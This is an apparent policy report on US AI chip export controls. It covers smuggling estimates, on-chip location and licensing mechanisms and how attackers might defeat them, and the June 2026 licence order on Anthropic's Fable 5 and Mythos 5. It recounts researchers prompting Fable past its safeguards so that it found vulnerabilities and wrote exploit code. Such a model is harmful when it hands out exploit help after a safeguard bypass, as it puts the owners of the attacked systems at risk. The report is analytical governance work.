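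It is less clear whether Megaspeed also smuggled chips. In an audit in late 2025, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. It later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies any smuggling. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations over server purchases.

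Grunewald also relays a claim from two people who know Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Some of those chips may be Megaspeed's own.

The next table converts the dollar figures into chips at the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000.

| Evidence | Value | Approximate number of chips |
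|---|---|---|
| Four prosecutions (Dennis) | $974 million | 29,000 |
| Malaysian trade gap, 2024–25 (Juniewicz) | $3.2 billion | 95,000 |
| Shipments linked to Alice Huang (Grunewald) | $7.5 billion | 240,000 (as reported) |
| Trade data for 2026 (Nanos and colleagues) | $11 billion | 325,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some goods twice. The last number is probably too high because newer chips cost more. Even so, 29,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days, so the goods in four prosecutions might have been enough to train one model at that scale if a single buyer had received them all.

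Nanos and colleagues also have private data, which their firm sells to subscribers. They conclude from it that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for roughly a million H100s.

### Rented chips and Chinese chips

China may get at least as much computing power from renting chips as from smuggling them. Foreign cloud services were on course to give China the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November.

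The forecast for 2027 predates the November rule, which could make it obsolete. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They also cite reports that some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. This disruption has lasted only a few weeks, so it can't show how much computing power Chinese companies will lose in the long run.

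They also point out that a gap remains because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives passed a bill on 12 January 2026 that would let the bureau regulate remote access more broadly, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. The bill had not become law by early December.

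China's own production of AI chips is growing from a low base. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, mainly because SMIC cannot get the best lithography machines and China probably won't produce its own before then.

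Huawei's output is still large compared with the needs of a single training run. Each of its best chips is about half as fast as an H100, so 1.5 million of them equal up to 750,000 H100s. A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. Weaker links between chips and less mature software would waste some of Huawei's capacity, but even half of it would be enough. China could therefore train one very large model despite the controls, but they limit how many such models Chinese companies can train, how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

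### Has the shortage held back Chinese models?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how far behind China is. Epoch AI has put that gap at six months to a year. China could be less far behind than this, since Chinese developers may have better unreleased models.

China is four years behind in chips but no more than a year behind in models. Smuggling and renting chips explain part of the difference, and the speed of progress across the field explains another part. Suppose Chinese developers increase their training compute fivefold a year, as the field has done since 2020, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Each year they could then match a model that would have needed 15 times their compute the year before. On those assumptions, a developer with a fifteenth of the leader's compute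 is one year behind, and one with a quarter is about six months behind. Distillation and published research shorten the lag further.

Even a severe chip shortage would delay Chinese developers by only months, so a short lag behind American developers does not prove that the controls have failed. The lag is not proof that they have worked either, because American developers were already ahead before the controls began in October 2022.

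The strongest argument that the controls hold China back concerns the chips themselves. Somala and Bye conclude that the controls limit both the speed of Huawei's chips and the number it can make. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticises the H200 sales for giving China high-end chips that it would not otherwise have, which help it build better frontier models. Chinese buyers also take the risk of buying Nvidia servers through shell companies, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet a good replacement.

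Others argue that efficiency gains and domestic production make the controls useless. If the purpose is to deny China a fixed ability, the controls largely just delay it. If Huawei stays four years behind Nvidia, its output in 2030 will be about the same as Nvidia's in 2026, or some 19 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies could then do with their own chips whatever a company could do with today's American chips. But if the purpose is to keep China behind the leader, efficiency gains matter less, because the leader can use the same methods on more chips.

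A third view is that the controls backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41 percent. Analysts expect the shift to continue, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The controls have almost certainly helped Huawei find customers, whose use of its chips and software leads to improvements in both.

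Market share is a poor measure of self-reliance. If a government restricts the supplier with 95 percent of a market, everyone else's share rises even if they make no more chips than before. China was also trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. The better measure is how much computing power Chinese factories can produce, which export controls on chipmaking machines still limit.

Much of the disagreement over export controls is about when AI will become decisive for national power. The controls weaken China now, but they strengthen Huawei later and give up the influence that comes from selling China its chips. Someone who expects AI to become decisive before 2030 has good reason to accept that tradeoff, while someone who expects it in 2040 should worry more about the lost influence.

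### Armed forces

The US restricts the whole of China because it cannot easily target the military separately. As CSIS explains in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is designed to make the best commercial AI available to the military. The January rule still requires exporters to certify that a sale does not breach the controls on military uses, but this certification has limited value if the military can use the buyer's models anyway.

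Many military uses need few data-centre chips. A drone that recognises targets on its own carries a small processor, much less powerful than the chips these controls cover. Planning staff could run a large open-weight model on one or two servers. A hacking unit running 10,000 AI agents would need between 400 and 4,500 chips, fewer than have been smuggled in some single cases.

Other uses need far more chips, such as analysing satellite images and intercepted calls around the clock, or training a frontier model solely for the armed forces. Weapons laboratories use supercomputers for simulations, and CSIS names China's top nuclear weapons laboratory among the blacklisted organisations that got round the controls.

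Even for the demanding uses, a national chip shortage may not affect the military much, because the government can supply it first. If China has the equivalent of a million H100s or more and the military needs 50,000, companies and their customers will bear the shortage. The controls would then weaken the military mainly by leaving the models it gets from those companies months behind where they would otherwise be.

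Russia, Iran and North Korea are under the same controls and have no domestic chipmaker comparable to Huawei, so training a frontier model should be very hard for them. Running a Chinese open-weight model would be much easier, because the servers needed would fit in a van.

### Criminals, terrorists and novices

Almost none of the conditions for an effective chip control hold for small groups and individuals. Most of them use hosted models, and those who prefer open weights need only a laptop or a rented server. The November rule does not apply to a customer renting eight chips, about 1 percent of its threshold. It also covers companies from embargoed countries rather than criminals as such.

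Export controls also apply only when something crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so they don't stop an extremist in Ohio from buying the same graphics card as anyone else in the state.

Export controls may indirectly delay criminal groups that depend on open-weight models. The best of these models come from Chinese developers, so a chip shortage in China could mean that such groups wait a few more months for a new ability to become available to download. This effect depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models and on no one else releasing an equally good one first.

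## What could controls built into chips detect or prevent?

Export controls apply when someone sells or ships a chip. After that, the manufacturer usually can't tell where the chip is or who is using it. Controls built into chips could partly solve this problem, but only location checks are close to general use. These checks could expose smuggling of new chips, but they can't identify someone who rents a chip over the internet. Controls that measure how much work a chip does or stop it from running without permission are years away.

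### Checking location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from an American think tank, compared several ways of locating chips and found this one the most promising. It has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
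2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from that particular chip.
4. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's answer reaches the server after 2 milliseconds, the signal had one millisecond each way, so the chip is within about 200 km of the server. A cautious inspector would allow 300 km, the distance light travels in a millisecond in a vacuum, because radio signals can travel faster than signals in fibre.

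Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur, an answer from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 in a vacuum. An answer within 2 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen.

The chip's owner can slow the answer down but can't speed it up. A slow answer is ambiguous, because cables take indirect routes and busy networks delay data. An answer that takes 30 milliseconds fails to show that the chip is still in Malaysia, but it doesn't prove that the chip has left.

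Timing a chip's replies to several servers narrows the area it could be in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for making such checks compulsory, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). Either level of accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but places near a border are harder. Hanoi is about 87 miles (140 km) from China, so a reply that reached a server there in 2 milliseconds could have come from the Chinese side.

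A system for verifying chips' locations would be cheap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that it would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Good accuracy worldwide might take more servers, but fewer than 500, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. According to the same article, the chips already have the necessary hardware, so Nvidia would only have to update their firmware (built-in software).

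A location check could detect chips smuggled to China through Southeast Asia, the usual route, because they would respond too slowly or not at all. But a chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected, so the check can't distinguish a smuggled server that doesn't respond from one still boxed in a warehouse. Smugglers can also keep the chips offline and still use them. The manufacturer would notice that the chips weren't responding and could refuse to sell the buyer any more. Losing access to future chips is a serious threat to a cloud company that buys them every year, but not to a shell company set up for one order.

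The check does not detect remote users. If a Chinese company rents a server in Kuala Lumpur, the chip stays where it should be and all its answers arrive on time. The November rule on remote access requires licences in that case.

The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key could send the chip to China and leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each chip by small physical variations in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

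### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already offers free software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software estimates a chip's location from signal delay and other data that servers report, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software currently monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is probably at most a few percent of the AI chips in use.

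Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse. Voltgrid News relays a report that the tool depends on signed answers that work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's two newest generations. That would leave out the A100s and H100s already in circulation. Developers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, so the limit seems to come more from Nvidia's software than from the chips.

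In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). "Infeasible" is also hard to defend now that Nvidia is imposing location software on its own customers. "Untested" is a fairer complaint, because the 100,000 chips belong to customers who chose to use the tool, whereas smugglers will try to defeat it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory checks, replies that trade associations are demanding proof at worldwide scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

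The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Eight members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Foster, a US lawmaker, had originally also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The 2025 draft did not go that far and, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process.

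*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to foreign countries or transferred within them. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location check or a periodic audit of the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who expect a visit can hide the evidence. This is a good objection, and the department could address it in the detailed rules.

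The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026, but it probably will be soon. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills the day before. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed to add the act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text of this one had not yet been published, and it may differ from the March version.

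### Controls that would do more than report location

Remote attestation lets an outsider verify what software a chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, then uses the key to sign a report of its software and settings. An outside computer compares the report with the expected values. The H100 already has this feature, which cloud companies use to protect customers' data. A regulator could use something similar to confirm that a developer had run a particular safety test, without seeing the model. But according to Ansari, as of April 2026 existing versions covered only single chips, not clusters, so they could not verify a frontier training run. Researchers had also repeatedly broken SGX, an older Intel system that protects software in a similar way.

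A usage meter would count a chip's operations and report a signed total. An inspector would add up the totals for a whole data centre. In a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 chips, each chip would report about 3.5×10^21 operations. The inspector could not tell from the sum whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also leave some chips out of the count, so metering would need a register of chips. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so a dishonest owner might be able to falsify the figures.

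An offline licence would go further and stop a chip from working unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that works roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that contains the number and a usage allowance.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key fixed in its circuits. Because each licence matches one random number, the owner can't use an old licence again.
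4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. In RAND's version, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance, so a thousand smuggled chips would do the work of ten. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests that the idea is commercially practical. Keeping a chip offline defeats a location check but would not defeat this control. A front company could still apply for licences in its own name, so the licensing authority would probably want a location check before each renewal.

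The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything connected to it, inside a sealed enclosure. All instructions and data pass through this processor, so it can record how much computing a training run used, or block a run that exceeds a limit. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. It could also help prove that a data centre did not train a large model, by accounting for all the computing the chips did.

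*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypting the links between chips so that a regulator can verify or limit how many chips can work together. But limits on cluster size are becoming less useful. Ansari notes that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections.

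FlexHEG is only a design. Its proposers say that early versions may have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

### How ready are they?

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims and seven enforce rules. The table gives the ratings for the five kinds described here.

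| Mechanism | What it would detect or prevent | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Detects that a chip may have moved | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Remote attestation | Detects altered or undeclared software | Near-term using commercial features; needs research to withstand a state |
| Usage metering | Detects undeclared large-scale computing | Needs research |
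| Offline licence | Prevents use without permission | Needs research |
| Guarantee processor | Detects or prevents breaches of set rules | Needs research |

Most of the mechanisms that governments could use immediately are outside the chip, such as cloud companies' billing records, electricity meters and inspections of data centres. The mechanisms most needed for an international treaty, including metering, off-switches and "proof of training", are among the least mature. In proof of training, a developer saves copies of a model during training so that an inspector can rerun parts of the process. A national regulator can take a company to court for lying, but treaty inspectors have much less power over a state that owns the chips and the data centre, so they need evidence that the state cannot easily forge.

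Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Chipmakers may be further ahead than their publications suggest, as Nvidia turned out to be with location checks.

Metering would still take five and a half to eight years to put in place, based on one estimate that Ansari cites of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough of the new chips are in use. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 145,000 chips to train today would take about 340 of the same chips after five and a half years and about 22 after eight. Meters could then help to enforce a limit on the most advanced models of the 2030s, but they would arrive too late to prevent anyone from obtaining today's abilities.

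### How secure does a chip have to be?

An owner who wants to defeat these controls can take the chip apart. Ansari divides such adversaries into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in software, and signed firmware can stop much of that. Well-funded groups outside government can buy equipment to extract secret keys by measuring a chip's power use, or to disrupt a licence check by briefly changing the voltage. Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against such attacks. States with specialised laboratories can edit a chip's circuits directly.

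The best laboratories could probably defeat any chip, but Ansari argues that controls can still work. A control is enough against the first two groups if breaking it costs more than obeying it, and against states if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, which is roughly how nuclear inspections work. Physical attacks also have to be repeated on every chip. A laboratory that can defeat one chip a week would need more than 550 years to defeat the 29,000 chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run, and a hundred such laboratories would need more than five years.

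This argument works well for large training runs but badly for small operations. The same laboratory could free eight chips in two months, which is enough to run one large open-weight model. The argument also fails if a single attack reveals a software flaw that can be exploited on every chip. A state might also have someone insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states.

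A company that is allowed to own the chips can weigh the cost of breaking a control against the cost of obeying it. A Chinese company that can't legally buy a B200 doesn't have the option of obeying, so it will compare the cost of breaking the control with the cost of renting chips or buying from Huawei. Evidence of tampering matters only if an inspector will eventually see the chip, which treaty members might agree to but smugglers won't.

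### Who is out of reach?

Controls built into chips would do little about chips already sold. A firmware update could add location checks to some of them, but a smuggler has no reason to install it, and offline licences like Petrie's need new circuits. The controls also wouldn't cover chips made in China, since the US can't require Huawei to include them.

The 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware. This spares millions of gamers but leaves a gap. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI. They recommend aiming on-chip controls at the few developers with the largest clusters. The controls would barely affect small users, because even a perfect usage meter would record a political botnet as a couple of hours of ordinary work.

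The controls could apply to companies and states that need thousands of new American chips. They could also apply to the leading American developers, which export controls don't restrict, if Congress or a treaty required metering or licences within the United States.

### Objections to building controls into chips

The most serious objection is about sovereignty. If chips stop working without American permission, every country that buys them depends on the US for a growing part of its economy. Ansari considers this a political problem that better engineering can't solve. One proposed answer is to require permission from several governments, but nobody has worked out the details, and a dispute among the governments could leave everyone's licences unrenewed. Using only location checks is a better answer for now, because they leave the chip running whatever the result. But even these checks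 may push some buyers towards Huawei. China has already objected to the bills (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Location checks raise fewer privacy problems than the other controls because they reveal a rough position, which the exporter usually had to declare anyway. Meters and attestation could reveal a company's research plans to a regulator or a rival. Designers can reduce this risk by having the chip confirm only that a total is below a limit, although this also reduces what an inspector can verify.

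An oppressive government might also use the controls to cut off researchers it dislikes, and large AI companies might lobby for licence rules that keep smaller rivals out. With offline licences, anyone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and an attacker who shut down the licensing authority could disable chips everywhere once their allowances ran out. Larger allowances would reduce that danger but let smuggled chips run for longer.

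Export rules also burden some buyers who have done nothing wrong. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new rules risk "vilifying an entire region". O'Gara and colleagues argue that location checks could ease this problem, because a government that can see where chips are has less reason to restrict whole countries. Rudometkin said his company would gladly use Nvidia's software if it helped customers get their chips approved.

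## Can an export control work on a model instead of a chip?

An export control can stop a company from sending a model's weights abroad, and in June 2026 the US government used one to get two hosted models switched off within hours. Export controls can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. They also sort users by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether someone means harm.

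### Why a model is harder to control than a chip

Unlike a chip smuggled to China, a model's weights can be copied without removing the original, and whoever has a copy can make as many more as they like. A trillion-parameter model compressed to 500 gigabytes takes a little over an hour to send over a one-gigabit office connection, without passing through customs. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that authorities need audits and digital forensics to detect such transfers, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

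Foreigners can also use a hosted model without receiving a copy. A rival without a copy or an account can still train a similar model, and doing so takes less computing power each year.

An export control could apply to the model's weights, to dangerous answers or to any use of the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights the best legal fit. But a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect the developer's foreign staff but few customers. A control on dangerous answers would depend on how well the developer's filters work. A control on any use would shut out every foreign user, including harmless ones.

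Open-weight models mostly escape all three, because export rules generally exempt information in the public domain.

### Encryption, hacking tools and the AI Diffusion Rule

For much of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption software, and many complied by selling foreigners a weaker version. The controls did much less to stop individuals. Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991, and supporters later exported the source code legally as a printed book. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000. A federal appeals court held that year that the First Amendment protects source code, so Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, slightly overstates the case by considering it settled since those disputes that governments can control code.

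Controls on hacking tools ran into a different problem. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control tools for creating and directing "intrusion software", which secretly breaks into devices. When the United States proposed its own rule in 2015, security researchers objected that it would also restrict ordinary defensive work, such as telling a foreign colleague about a newly found flaw. The group added exemptions in 2017, and the American rule took effect only in 2022.

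The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to put model weights on the US control list. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and formally removed it only in November 2026.

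The rule would have affected a company that wanted to put its best model on servers abroad, but not foreigners using the model over the internet. Its threshold would also have become outdated, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, according to figures that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

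Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not promise to withdraw it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei that this was a "bad decision".

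On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person", wherever they were. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the wording. "Foreign person" excludes US citizens and permanent residents but includes other foreigners living in the United States, such as some of Anthropic's employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

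On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff use Mythos again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

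Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

### Is answering a foreigner's question an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used that provision before, according to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

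The other provision lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department regularly sends similar letters to chip companies about particular customers. This order was the first to cover every foreigner in the world, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve even people with no connection to military intelligence.

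It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country, but a Fable user sees only the model's answers. The bureau had long advised companies that remote use was not an export, and the House would have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act if the bureau already had power over remote use.

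The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible, so giving access might count as releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from object code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

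Rozenshtein, who finds the order's legal basis plausible, suggests another route, in which a model's answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary for building controlled hacking tools. That could justify controlling some answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The order lasted another week. The bureau's November rule on rented computing power has a stronger legal basis, because it requires a licence for the chips in the data centre, and chips are plainly goods.

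### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit. On these results, the reported bypass added almost no risk, because anyone could already download a model that would do the same work.

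Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others supported it. A security researcher who had seen the findings said that Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI", according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, disagreed, saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The officials who spoke of proof did so anonymously.

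Anthropic's tests also don't address the risk that may have worried the government most, which is that a small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using what Anthropic calls the most effective model for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. It also described the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report as simple and already known, which makes them a poor test of what Fable could find in new code.

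### The three threats

Officials and reporters have connected the order with three threats. The table applies the five questions to each.

| Question | Misuse by any user | Access by a China-linked group | Copying by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the order deny? | Fable: to foreigners on paper, to everyone in practice | Mythos, through a partner's account | Answers to train on |
| Does the actor need it? | Only for attacks that weaker models can't help with | Yes, unless it has something as good | Yes, to copy this particular model |
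| In what quantity? | One account | One account | At least a thousand or so answers |
| What substitutes exist? | Kimi K2.7 and others, for the reported tasks | China's own models and skilled hackers | Other American models; original research |
| Deny, delay or detect? | Delay of 18 days, then a better filter | Delay, then a list of approved partners | Delay |

The dispute over Amazon's report was about misuse by any user, and the order was poorly suited to that threat because an American criminal could have used the same prompts as a foreign one. The order stopped Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If the company had been able to check passports that evening, it would have blocked only foreigners, which would have followed the order more precisely but prevented less misuse.

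IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the government wanted a safety measure and used export control because no other legal tool was immediately available. That seems right, since the order affected misuse mainly through Anthropic, which needs legal permission to operate and had to fix the problem to get its product back. The new filter then applied to every user, American or not.

The same pressure may work without an order. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate (S&P Global, 2026).

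**Access by a China-linked group.** An export control suits this threat much better, because the concern is entirely about the user's links to a foreign state. The evidence that such a group got into Mythos is thin. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one anonymous source for the claim that officials suspected it. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the bypass and the controls.

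Two anonymous White House officials gave the Washington Post a second account, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Anthropic had sent the government a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then added 50 more without promptly telling it. Officials reportedly suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of links with China. South Korea's three big operators all deny involvement. SK Telecom, which had access to Mythos, said there was no basis for connecting it with China. The two accounts may well describe the same suspicion.

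Even if the suspicion was correct, the government could have asked Anthropic to remove that company's access. Turning Fable off worldwide did nothing to stop a group that was using Mythos. The list of approved partners in the second letter matched the threat more closely, though a spy can still use an approved partner's account.

It is also unclear how much China would gain. James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, points to a Chinese announcement of two or three programs said to find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. The announcement doesn't prove that they can, but China also has skilled hackers, and Lewis considers attackers' skill more important than their tools.

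Albergotti mentions that China could attempt to copy the models by distillation, but doesn't attribute the concern to an official. Switching the models off stops anyone from collecting their answers. But Anthropic already bars users in China, so a Chinese developer has to disguise its accounts, and a licence rule would not make those accounts easier to detect. It would give Anthropic a stronger reason to look for them, because each one could expose the company to penalties. Meanwhile, the developer could collect answers from GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover.

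### Was the order justified?

The best argument for the order is that officials had to decide quickly and could not undo the harm if they wrongly left the model unrestricted. Once someone has used a model to break into a power company, improving its filter won't reverse the damage. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. One restricts a model only if it adds to what attackers can already do, and the other restricts any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence relies on the first. Hoefer thinks the second is harder to dismiss than its critics admit, because waiting for proof that an ability is new may mean acting after it has spread.

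The government also had few alternatives. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up only a voluntary system for testing models before release. Anthropic had declined a voluntary request, and officials called the export control a last resort. They lifted the control within three weeks, after getting a better filter and a promise of cooperation.

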